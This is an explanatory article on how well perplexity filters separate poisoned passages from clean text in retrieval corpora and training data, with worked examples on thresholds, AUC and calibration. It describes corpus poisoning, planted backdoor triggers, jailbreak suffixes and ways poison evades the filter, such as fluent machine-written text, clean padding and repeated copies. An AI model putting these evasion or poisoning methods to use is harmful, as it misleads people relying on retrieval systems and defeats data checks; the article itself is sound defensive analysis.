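# Perplexity filtering against poisoned text: how well language-model likelihood separates adversarial passages from clean ones

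## Poisoned text and the idea of scoring it with a language model

Poisoned text is text that someone has placed in a corpus to make a system misbehave when it trains on the corpus or retrieves from it. Perplexity filtering looks for this text by running every passage through a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to words, and removing the passages whose words are too improbable. The score is usually perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Published results range from almost perfect separation of poisoned and clean text to little better than guessing, depending mostly on how the attacker wrote the poison.

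### Where poison enters

One place an attacker can plant text is a retrieval corpus, the collection of passages that a search or question-answering system looks things up in. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component called the retriever picks the few passages closest to the user's question and a language model writes an answer from them. Suppose the corpus includes a public wiki, and someone adds a page with a false phone number for a bank's fraud line. A customer who asks for the number may now get the attacker's, even though the retriever and the model are unchanged.

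*RAGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. It assumes an attacker who can change the corpus but not the model's weights, the users' queries or the prompts. The attacker's passage has to rank high enough for the retriever to return it (*RAGuard* takes five passages per question), and then it has to mislead the model that writes the answer. A passage made for either purpose is called an adversarial passage. Some of these passages are gibberish because ranking doesn't depend on grammar. Modern retrievers convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compare the lists. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) exploits this with strings of tokens that no reader would take for English.

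Attackers can also poison a model's training data. Developers train large language models on huge amounts of public web text, so anyone who posts online may be writing future training data, as Anthropic points out. An attacker can use this to plant a trigger, which is a word, phrase or pattern that activates hidden behaviour in the finished model. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English-French models, describes a harmless example. The models' developers deliberately put two trigger sequences into the training data so that researchers could practise detection on a real case. One was meant to switch the model's output from English to French, and the other from English to German.

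A small amount of poisoned text may be enough to plant a behaviour in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish on seeing the trigger, though for the largest model those documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the evidence on that question is less alarming. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked a different kind of planted behaviour through those later stages.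 With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter model still showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. In runs at 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

A model with a planted trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests of the finished model can miss it, which is a good reason to inspect the data instead. Souly and colleagues name data filtering before training as one possible defence, and they note that the defender has an advantage because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects it.

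### Tokens and next-token probability

Language models work on tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens equal about 75 English words. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four.

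Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, ask what is likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Blue, green and clear are all good guesses, and refrigerator is a bad one. Scoring a text that already exists uses the same machinery. At each position the model computes probabilities for all the candidates, and the filter keeps only the one for the token that is actually there. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the whole text:

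P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given the tokens before it".

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy model that predicts each word from only the one before it, fitted to questions that people put to a restaurant database. For the sentence "I want English food", the factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68 (the last is for the sentence ending there), and their product is 0.000031. The product is so small mainly because of the 0.0011, the probability of "English" after "want". The callers seldom asked for English food. So one unexpected word can lower the score of a good sentence, and which words are unexpected depends on the model's training text.

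Almost every token in gibberish is unexpected, mainly because it doesn't follow from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin take an everyday sentence about noticing three guys on a sidewalk, shuffle its words, and point out that a language model would assign the shuffled version a far lower probability, even though every word in it is common. Random tokens are the extreme case. GPT-2, the model that most of these filters use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over them would give each a probability of about 0.00002. Tokens drawn at random get no higher probability than that on average under any model with the same vocabulary, because a model can raise the probability of one token only by lowering that of others.

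The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every token added, so long texts would tend to look worse than short ones. Filters therefore use a per-token average, which can be expressed as perplexity.

### The assumption behind the filter

Perplexity filtering assumes that adversarial documents have higher perplexity than benign ones under a trusted language model, as *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) states. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) explains the intuition that poisoned documents may be detectable because someone constructed them artificially. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on search systems and defences against them, describes a filter in which a pretrained model computes each document's perplexity and the system discards any document above a set threshold.

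A perplexity filter is appealing partly because it needs no samples of poisoned text. The main alternative is a classifier trained on known attacks. Liu and colleagues report that one such classifier reached 99.5% accuracy on the kind of attack it was trained on but did poorly on unseen ones. A perplexity filter isn't tuned to any particular attack, so in principle it could catch a new one when it first appears.

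Poisoned text does not have to read badly. Where it does, the oddness is a by-product of how the attacker made it. Someone who picks tokens purely to raise a retriever's score produces ungrammatical text, but someone who puts a false phone number on a wiki can do so in a normal sentence, since the wrong number does not affect the grammar. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not whether it is true or honestly meant.

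The assumption also requires clean text to have low perplexity. Plenty of clean text does not, including parts lists, tables that have lost their formatting, and passages dense with foreign names. A filter can therefore also fail by discarding good documents.

### Measuring a filter

These two ways of failing call for two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned passages that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean passages that it flags. Take ten invented passages, six clean and four poisoned, with these perplexities:

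- clean: 18, 22, 25, 28, 40, 95
- poisoned: 35, 120, 300, 900

The filter flags everything above the threshold, and both rates depend on where the threshold sits.

| Threshold | Poisoned passages flagged | True positive rate | Clean passages flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 30 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 6 | 33% |

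Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 filters out one more clean passage without catching any more poisoned ones. Lowering it to 30 catches the last poisoned passage but also removes a third of the clean ones.

Researchers can compare filters without choosing a threshold by using the AUC, or "area under the curve", where the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, which Google's teaching page *Classification* illustrates with spam. Here, it is the chance that a random poisoned passage scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. The four poisoned and six clean passages make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The poisoned passages at 120, 300 and 900 score higher than all six clean ones, which gives 18 pairs, and the one at 35 scores higher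 than four. The total is 22 out of 24 pairs, an AUC of about 0.92.

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. If the four poisoned passages had scored between 10 and 13, every clean passage would look more suspicious than every poisoned one. The AUC would be 0, and lowering the threshold would flag all the clean passages before any poisoned one.

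A high AUC or a low false positive rate can make a filter look better than it is. The filter in the example has an AUC of 0.92, but it cannot catch the fourth poisoned passage without discarding two clean ones. A low false positive rate can still mean many discarded passages when the corpus is large. One of the corpora that Zhong and colleagues attacked holds 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would discard about 26,800 clean passages from it, while the attacker may have added only ten poisoned ones.

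### Kinds of poison

Researchers have tried likelihood filters on several kinds of poisoned text, and the kinds leave very different traces in the score.

- An attacker makes a **token-swapped passage** by replacing tokens one at a time to raise a target score, with no regard for grammar.
- **Small edits** leave a genuine document mostly intact and swap a few words for synonyms, or slip in a phrase or a sentence, to lift its place in the search results.
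- **Triggers** planted in training data began as particular words or phrases, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes later ones that consist of a sentence structure or a writing style, with no odd word to find.
- **Fluent poison** is grammatical and reads naturally, often because a language model wrote it.

The assumption holds for token-swapped passages. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2 separated theirs from Wikipedia text almost perfectly, but they warned that an attacker might get around this by building natural language into the attack. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports weaker separation for poison written by language models. The AUC was 0.548, barely above chance, on Natural Questions, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia. It was 0.760 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, which means that about one in four pairs of poisoned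 and clean passages was still ranked in the wrong order. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, a standard filter for high perplexity missed every poisoned passage.

Averaging creates a different problem for detecting small edits and single-word triggers. If an attacker changes three tokens in a 300-token passage, most of the other 297 will score about the same as before, so the average may hardly change.

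### Why GPT-2

The scoring model is the language model that supplies the probabilities. Much of this literature uses OpenAI's GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues designed it to assign a probability to any Unicode string without preprocessing (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019), which suits a filter because poisoned text may contain almost anything. They trained it on about 8 million web documents on a wide range of subjects, in four sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all small by current standards. OpenAI then published the weights, including the largest version's, so anyone can run the model and compute the probabilities. In 2024, Liu and colleagues listed GPT-2 perplexity among the widely adopted measures of how natural an attacked document reads.

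Jurafsky and Martin warn that a language model assigns artificially high probabilities to text from its own training data, which could give a clean corpus misleadingly low perplexity. Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia documents from GPT-2's training set, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the near-perfect separation on Wikipedia passages, though copies of Wikipedia text from other sites may have remained in the training set.

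Researchers now use newer scoring models as well. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* still used GPT-2 in 2026, while *Beyond Explicit Refusals* used Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. Raw scores from different models are not comparable, so a threshold chosen for one model must be reset for another. On one benchmark of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues measured a perplexity of 29.41 with the smallest GPT-2 and 18.34 with the largest.

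## Computing a likelihood score for a passage

A filter splits the passage into tokens, runs the scoring model over them once and averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. This average is the mean log-likelihood, and exponentiating its negative gives the perplexity. The result depends on the scoring model, the length of the passage and a few details that papers handle differently.

### From tokens to perplexity

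Every language model comes with a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary. The model takes the whole list of numbers at once and returns a prediction of the next token at each position, so one run over a 300-token passage gives all the probabilities the filter needs. Generating 300 tokens would normally take 300 runs, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The output at position 5 is a prediction of token 6, so the program must look up the probability of token 6 there. If it looks up token 5 instead, it will produce plausible but meaningless numbers.

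The filter adds logarithms because multiplying the probabilities themselves soon fails. If 300 tokens each have a probability of 0.05, their product is about 10⁻³⁹⁰, which is too small for a computer's standard number format. The formulas, for a passage of n tokens and with natural logarithms, are:

mean log-likelihood = (1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

perplexity = exp(−mean log-likelihood)

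Here is the calculation for an invented passage of four tokens, first as it stands and then with a very improbable last token.

| Token | Probability | Log | Probability, odd last token | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| Mean log-likelihood | | −1.38 | | −3.45 |
| Perplexity | | 4.0 | | 31.6 |

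A model that chose evenly among four tokens at every position would have a perplexity of 4.0. The odd token raises the perplexity to 31.6 only because the passage is so short. In a 100-token passage with the same starting average, one token with a probability of 0.0001 would raise the perplexity from 4.0 to 4.3.

### Log scale or raw perplexity

Mean log-likelihood and perplexity contain the same information, so any threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other, and the AUC is the same for both. For example, *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) flags passages with a GPT-2 perplexity above 200, which is equivalent to a mean log-likelihood below −5.30.

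The scale does matter when averaging scores over many passages. The four poisoned passages in the earlier example had perplexities of 35, 120, 300 and 900. Their ordinary average is 339, mostly because of the last one. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 184. A few strange documents can raise an average of raw perplexities in the same way, so the log scale is usually better for averages, standard deviations and plots.

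Readers need to know the base of the logarithm to compare log-perplexities across papers, although it doesn't affect how passages rank. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) plotted log-perplexities for a biomedical corpus and found a median of about 1.0 for clean documents and close to 5.0 for gibberish that an attack had optimised token by token. These medians correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 148 if the logarithms are natural, or 10 and 100,000 if they are base 10.

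### Choosing the scoring model

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* computes its scores with GPT-2. So do *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), which presents an attack that makes question-answering systems refuse to answer, and *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which studies web pages rewritten to win citations from AI search engines. Other studies use larger models. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses Llama 2, and Chen and colleagues use Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

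A larger model predicts ordinary English better, but it doesn't necessarily filter better, because filtering depends on the gap in perplexity between clean and poisoned text. The gap should widen for token-swapped gibberish, since clean text becomes more predictable while near-random tokens stay unpredictable. For fluent poison, a larger model may lower the perplexity of both, and if another language model wrote the poison, its perplexity could fall further than that of human writing. An instruction-tuned model such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct has had further training in answering requests, so it may assign lower perplexity to text that resembles a chatbot's answers than a model trained only on general text would.

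The way to choose a scoring model for a given corpus is to score the same poisoned and clean passages with each candidate and compare the AUCs. Comparing AUCs across papers is less reliable because the passages differ as well as the model. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) used GPT-2 throughout and got very different AUCs when only the text changed. They first scored passages from *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an attack whose passages consist of the target question followed by text that a language model wrote. The AUC was 0.773 for questions from Natural Questions. When they built passages from the same template for a medical corpus, the AUC was 0.993.

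The scoring model's size and training text both affect the score. A model assigns low probability to drug names, case citations and ticker symbols if its training text contained few of them, so a clean specialist corpus can have high perplexity throughout. Using GPT-2, Li and colleagues found that 99% of 120 benign web documents had a perplexity of about 45.6 or less. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, also using GPT-2, reports an average of 46.6 for clean documents from the financial question set FiQA. A threshold of 45.6 would therefore pass nearly all of the web documents but flag a FiQA document of average perplexity. Subject matter may not be the only reason for the difference, since the documents also differ in length and a few outliers may have raised the FiQA average.

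One remedy is to train the scoring model further on trusted text from the same field. If a defender trains the model on the corpus that needs filtering, any poison in it becomes more predictable too, especially if the attacker inserted many near-identical copies. Training on the clean passages themselves also makes their scores misleadingly low, so new clean passages will look suspicious by comparison.

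Scoring passages takes a modest amount of computation, and smaller models need less. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. A million passages of 100 words contain about 133 million tokens, so the smallest GPT-2 needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations to score them. A graphics processor that sustains 50 trillion operations a second would finish in about ten minutes. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about ten hours. These estimates are optimistic because programs rarely keep the processor fully busy, particularly with small models.

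Scoring is slower without a graphics processor. Kumar and Sahaym measured an average of 503 milliseconds per query for GPT-2 scoring on a desktop CPU, where each query retrieves several candidate passages. At ten candidates per query, a million passages would take about 14 hours, and at fifty, just under three. On the same machine, a small classifier that Kumar and Sahaym had trained took only 6 milliseconds per query, and a method that checks whether the passages contradict one another took more than 7 seconds. A perplexity score depends only on the passage and not on the question, so the system can avoid the delay at query time by computing the score once, when the passage enters the corpus, and storing it.

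### Passage length

Dividing by the number of tokens removes the most obvious effect of length, but an average over few tokens is still noisy. Suppose the log-probabilities of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 and, for simplicity, are independent. The average over 20 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.67, so perplexity typically varies by a factor of almost two by chance. Over 200 tokens the factor is about 1.2. A single surname can therefore push a photo caption or a two-line forum post across a threshold.

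Short passages also tend to have higher perplexity. The model has little context at the start of a text, and its predictions improve as the subject becomes clear. Most of the tokens in a 30-token passage come from this early stretch, which has little effect on the score of a 1,000-token article. It therefore makes sense to compare a passage with clean passages of similar length, and to distrust any score computed from a couple of dozen tokens.

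The score also depends on the unit used for averaging. Suppose a rare word has a probability of 0.0001, or a log-likelihood of −9.2. If the tokeniser treats the word as one token, the average includes a single value of −9.2. If it splits the word into four tokens, the first may be improbable, but the other three are usually easy to predict from it. The word's total is still −9.2, but its average is −2.3 per token. Per-token perplexity therefore tends to be lower when a tokeniser splits text more finely. Dividing the total log-likelihood by the number of words or characters makes scores easier to compare between models, but the per-token average works well enough within one filter.

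Length can also distort an experiment. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned retrieval corpora. In one of them, the poisoned passages had 119–162 words while every clean passage had 100, and a program that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.999. Any score that changes with length would partly reflect that difference, which would make it look better at detecting poison than it is. Matching the lengths of the two groups before scoring them removes the problem.

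The wording of padding matters more than its length. Kumar and Sahaym padded short medical poison until it was as long as the clean passages. When they padded it with clean prose, a GPT-2 perplexity threshold stopped working because most of the tokens in the average came from clean text. When they used shuffled words instead, the threshold caught every poisoned passage. The shuffled padding had the same length and vocabulary as the prose, so the prose's natural word order had lowered the poison's perplexity.

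### Long passages and the first token

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Documents in many retrieval corpora are much shorter than that. Chen and colleagues give average document lengths of 268 characters for HotpotQA and 472 for Natural Questions, or roughly 70 and 120 tokens at about four characters per token. The average document in TiEBe, a collection about recent world events, has 8,295 characters, or about 2,070 tokens, which exceeds GPT-2's limit.

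The crudest solution is to score only the first 1,024 tokens, which leaves the rest unchecked. Another is to cut the document into separate blocks and score each one. This covers everything, but every block begins without context, so the first few dozen tokens of each look less predictable than they are.

Overlapping windows avoid most of this. With windows of 1,024 tokens and a step of 512, the first window covers tokens 1 to 1,024 and scores all of them. The second covers tokens 513 to 1,536, but the filter keeps only the scores for tokens 1,025 to 1,536, each of which has at least 512 tokens of context. Later windows work the same way. Every token counts once, and the method takes about twice as much computation as separate blocks. Li and colleagues used a sliding window of this general kind for their GPT-2 filter.

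The filter should pool the log-probabilities from all the windows before it exponentiates. If two equally long parts of a document have mean log-likelihoods of −3 and −6, their perplexities are 20 and 403, which average 212, but the perplexity of the whole document is exp(4.5), or 90. Some filters deliberately keep the parts separate. The one in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), for example, looks for large differences between sections of a passage.

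GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it, so it cannot predict the first token of a passage. Li and colleagues leave that token out, starting the sum at the second token and dividing by one less than the number of tokens. *Hoist with His Own Petard* uses the same divisor. The alternative is to start the passage with the special token that separated documents in GPT-2's training data, so that the model can predict the first real token from it.

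In the four-token example, leaving out the first token changes the perplexity from 4.0 to 3.7. Leaving it out of the sum but still dividing by four would give 2.7, which is wrong. These differences are small for a passage of several hundred tokens, but they can move a very short passage's score across the threshold, so the filter must score the clean passages that set the threshold the same way as the passages it later checks.

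### Why repeated text scores as predictable

Language models learn from text in which names, phrases and whole sentences recur. Once a phrase has appeared in a document, it becomes much more likely to appear again, and a model that has learned this assigns high probabilities to repeats. When the first few words of a sentence match an earlier one, the best guess for the next word is the word that followed last time. Even a string of random tokens, which is almost impossible to predict the first time, is easy to predict the second time because the model can continue the pattern from the first copy.

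Repeating a passage can greatly lower its perplexity. Suppose an odd passage has a mean log-likelihood of −5, which is a perplexity of 148. If the tokens in a second copy average −0.5, the two copies together average −2.75, a perplexity of about 16. A third copy, also at −0.5, brings the average to −2.0 and the perplexity to 7.4. The tokens in the first copy are as improbable as before, but they now make up only a third of the passage. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports the same pattern in GPT-2 scores, where repeating the planted text within a poisoned document was enough to make it pass as clean.

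Song lyrics, standard contracts and web pages that repeat the same menu can all have lower perplexity than a well-written article, so low perplexity is not a sign of good writing.

In four of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, the experimenters repeated a piece of the poisoned text two to ten times within the passage. A perplexity filter would probably look weaker on such passages than on the same text without the repeats.

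### Perplexities credited to a tokeniser

Several papers on poisoned retrieval corpora report perplexities without naming a model that could have produced them. *PoisonedRAG* attributes its scores to "the cl100k_base model from OpenAI tiktoken". But tiktoken is a tokeniser library, and cl100k_base is one of its vocabularies, a list of about 100,000 tokens with rules for splitting text into them. It assigns no probabilities. With the vocabulary alone, one could at best treat all tokens as equally probable, which would give every passage the same perplexity of about 100,000.

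Other papers have repeated this description. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), which attacks systems that organise their corpus as a graph, also calls cl100k_base a model and cites earlier work for the practice. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, an attack on automated fact-checking, correctly call it a tokeniser but still describe using it to compute perplexity. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) do the same in *AIP*, an attack that works through instruction prompts shared online.

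The scores varied from passage to passage, so they presumably came from a model, or at least from a table of token frequencies. The model could have been one of the OpenAI models that use the cl100k_base vocabulary. It is unlikely to have been GPT-2 given cl100k_base token IDs, because GPT-2 has its own vocabulary, about half the size, where the same IDs stand for different strings and the higher ones do not exist. Without the model's name, nobody can reproduce the scores or reuse a threshold based on them. The detection rates in these papers, some of them worse than guessing, are also weak evidence about how a GPT-2 filter would perform.

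In *AIP*, Chaturvedi and colleagues list perplexity and "fluency" as two separate defences, with detection rates of 26.67% and 33.33%. They define fluency as the average log-likelihood of the tokens under GPT-2, which is GPT-2 perplexity on a different scale. The two defences would have flagged the same documents if they had used the same scoring model and equivalent thresholds, so the gap must come from a difference in the model, the threshold or some other part of the set-up.

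*PoisonedRAG*'s conclusion that perplexity does not reliably detect its poisoned passages could still be correct despite the paper's faulty description. Kumar and Sahaym's scores allow a check with GPT-2, a model that anyone can download. The AUC of 0.773 is well above chance, but when Kumar and Sahaym set the threshold to flag about 1% of clean passages, the filter missed every poisoned one.

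## Setting the threshold on clean text

A defender can set the threshold without any poisoned text. The usual method is to score a sample of clean passages and set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of them scores above it.

### Calibrating by percentile

A defender can set the threshold at a percentile of the perplexities of clean passages. If the defender scores 10,000 clean passages and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, the filter flags 100 of them, a false positive rate of 1%. Choosing the percentile therefore sets the false positive rate. This works for a distribution of any shape, which is useful because a few clean passages usually have very high perplexities. These outliers distort a rule such as "three standard deviations above the mean", which would put the threshold at 332 for the clean Natural Questions passages in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, whose mean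 perplexity is 29.0.

The 1% false-positive rate holds automatically for the passages used to set the threshold, so it is weak evidence of the rate on new text. Measuring that rate requires running the filter on held-out clean passages, which played no part in the calibration. Li and colleagues set their threshold of 45.6 at the 99th percentile of 120 clean web documents. On new search queries, the filter flagged 252 of 5,544 clean documents, or 4.5%. (The test set repeats each clean document seven times, once per attack, so this amounts to 36 of 792.) It flagged 15 of the 616 manipulated documents, or 2.4%, so it was almost twice as likely to flag a clean document as a manipulated one.

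The calibration sample was probably too small, because one or two documents determine the 99th percentile of 120, and these 120 came from only 12 queries. Kumar and Sahaym also aimed for a 1% false-positive rate, with at most 200 calibration documents per corpus, and ended up at about 0.3%. The held-out sample must also be large. If the true rate is 1%, a check on 10,000 clean passages should produce roughly 80 to 120 flags, while a check on 120 should produce about one, and zero or three would not be surprising.

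*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) follows the same procedure but uses a trust score, on which low values are suspicious. It sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of a held-out clean sample, which gives a false positive rate of about 10%, then tests on separate clean and poisoned samples.

The calibration passages also need to be clean. The filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* takes its percentiles from a random sample of the corpus it defends, and that sample may already contain poison. This is mostly harmless when poison is rare. But if 2% of the sample is gibberish that scores above every clean passage, a threshold at the 99th percentile falls in the middle of the gibberish and lets half of it through.

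The same filter shows how false positives add up when a defender combines several tests. It flags a passage if the difference in perplexity between its two halves is unusually high or low, if either half has unusually high perplexity, or if the passage is unusually similar to the query. Each of the four cut-offs is set to flag 2.5% of the sample, so together they can flag up to 10% of clean text, and Kumar and Sahaym measured 9.8%.

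Some filters use a threshold that was not calibrated on clean text. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* sets its threshold at a GPT-2 perplexity of 200 because an earlier study had found that passages from one token-swapping attack all scored above 1,000. That finding is a good reason to expect the filter to catch the attack, but it doesn't show how much clean text also scores above 200.

### One threshold for several kinds of text

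Clean text from different sources has very different perplexity. *The Pile* (2021), which presents a training dataset assembled from 22 sources, gives GPT-2's results on each source in bits per byte. This is the same log-likelihood averaged over bytes instead of tokens, and a byte is about one character of English. Dividing by the number of tokens per byte and converting gives these approximate perplexities:

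| Source | Perplexity, smallest GPT-2 | Perplexity, largest GPT-2 | Bits per byte, smallest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers, often with code) | 14 | 8 | 1.30 |
| GitHub (code) | 17 | 13 | 1.79 |
| Wikipedia in English | 27 | 17 | 1.13 |
| Hacker News (forum) | 45 | 34 | 1.44 |
| European Parliament proceedings in 21 languages | 63 | 23 | 2.32 |

Financial text can also score high. The FiQA average of 46.6 in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* is close to the Hacker News figure, although it comes from only 100 documents.

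The low figures for code are surprising, since *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as content with naturally high perplexity. The figures are low partly because splitting text into more tokens lowers the perplexity per token, and GPT-2 splits code into almost twice as many tokens per byte as Wikipedia text. Measured per byte, code is much less predictable than Wikipedia text. The figures are also averages over whole files, where names and patterns recur, and a three-line snippet lacks that context.

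Suppose that log-perplexity within each source is normally distributed around that source's value for the smallest GPT-2, with a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure). A threshold set at the 99th percentile for Wikipedia, a perplexity of about 68, would then flag about 15% of passages from Hacker News and 42% of those from the parliamentary proceedings. It would flag almost nothing from Stack Exchange, where even a passage with a perplexity of 60, four times the typical value, would pass.

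Calibrating on a mixture of sources doesn't solve the problem. If 95% of the corpus is Wikipedia and 5% is parliamentary proceedings, a threshold of about 91 gives the intended overall false positive rate of 1%, but it flags 0.1% of the Wikipedia passages and 18% of the proceedings. The defender would notice this only by measuring the rate for each source separately.

Setting a separate threshold for each source corrects the rates, provided each source has enough clean text for calibration. But an attacker can then post to whichever source has the loosest threshold. A larger scoring model reduces the perplexity difference between some sources. With the largest GPT-2, the proceedings have about 1.4 times the perplexity of Wikipedia, down from 2.3 times, but Hacker News still has twice the perplexity of Wikipedia.

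### Ordinary prompts with high perplexity

Some of the early evidence on false positives comes from chatbot prompts. In 2023, researchers published an automatic method that adds a string of optimised tokens to the end of a harmful request so that a chatbot will comply. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with this method and compared their GPT-2 perplexity with that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200 except those that still ended in the method's starting string of 20 exclamation marks. These scored below 18 because of the repetition, and Alon and Kamfonas did not count them as real attacks.

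The difficulty was that some clean prompts had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation, especially ones that included code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages. A few one-word replies, such as "yes" and "continue", had no perplexity, presumably because GPT-2 cannot score the first token and they had only one.

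Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier made of decision trees on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Length helps because the attack adds a long string to a complete request, whereas most of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexities were very short. A perplexity of 1,000 is therefore much more suspicious in a long prompt than in a three-word one.

The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, giving more weight to the first. On machine-made attacks, a plain perplexity threshold of 400 scored 87.0%, a threshold of 1,000 scored 91.6%, and the classifier scored 99.1%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written attacks, which had perplexity similar to that of ordinary text.

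The F2 scores also allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If the threshold of 400 caught nearly all the machine-made attacks, as their distribution suggests, then an F2 of 87.0% means a little under 60% of the flagged prompts were attacks. That implies about 250 false positives among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts, or about 1%.

A filter that accepts every clean prompt in one dataset can reject some in another. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a filter that caught every optimised attack and let through every prompt in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests in plain English. According to Alon and Kamfonas, the same approach rejected roughly 7% of prompts on average on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions.

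### When poison is rare

A false positive rate of 1% left more than half the flags correct in Alon and Kamfonas's test because about one test prompt in 75 was an attack. Poison in a retrieval corpus can be far rarer. The Natural Questions corpus that Zhong and colleagues attacked has 2,681,468 passages, and ten adversarial passages were enough to mislead the most vulnerable retriever on 98% of test questions. The share of flags that are correct is

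correct share = poisoned passages caught / (poisoned passages caught + false positive rate × clean passages)

At a false positive rate of 1%, a filter that catches all ten poisoned passages also flags about 26,800 clean ones, so 0.037% of the flagged passages (10 of 26,825) are poisoned. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 220 hours to check them all.

For half the flags to be correct, the filter must flag no more clean passages than poisoned ones. The false positive rate can then be at most 10 / 2,681,458, which is about 0.00037%, or one clean passage in 268,000. If the filter catches only five of the ten, the rate has to be half that. Smaller corpora are less demanding, as the same calculation shows for other collections that Zhong and colleagues attacked, again with ten poisoned passages:

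| Corpus | Passages | False flags at 1% | Correct share at 1% | False positive rate for half to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 26,815 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| Quora (forum questions) | 522,391 | 5,224 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 576 | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 25,657 | 257 | 3.7% | 0.04% |

Rates this low are hard to verify. If a filter flags none of n clean passages, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in 268,000 would take about 800,000 clean passages with none flagged.

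The defender can avoid discarding some clean passages by ranking the whole corpus by perplexity and reading from the highest score down. If the ten poisoned passages are token-swapped gibberish, they may well be among the top few hundred, which a person can check in an afternoon. Deleting everything above the 99th percentile instead would remove the same ten passages along with 26,800 clean ones.

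When a filter checks only the passages retrieved for each question, a flag is fairly likely to be correct if an attacker has targeted that question, because several of the ten retrieved passages may be poisoned. But most questions are not targets. At a false positive rate of 1%, and assuming independent errors, the filter would remove at least one clean passage from the results for almost 10% of these questions, which would reduce search quality.

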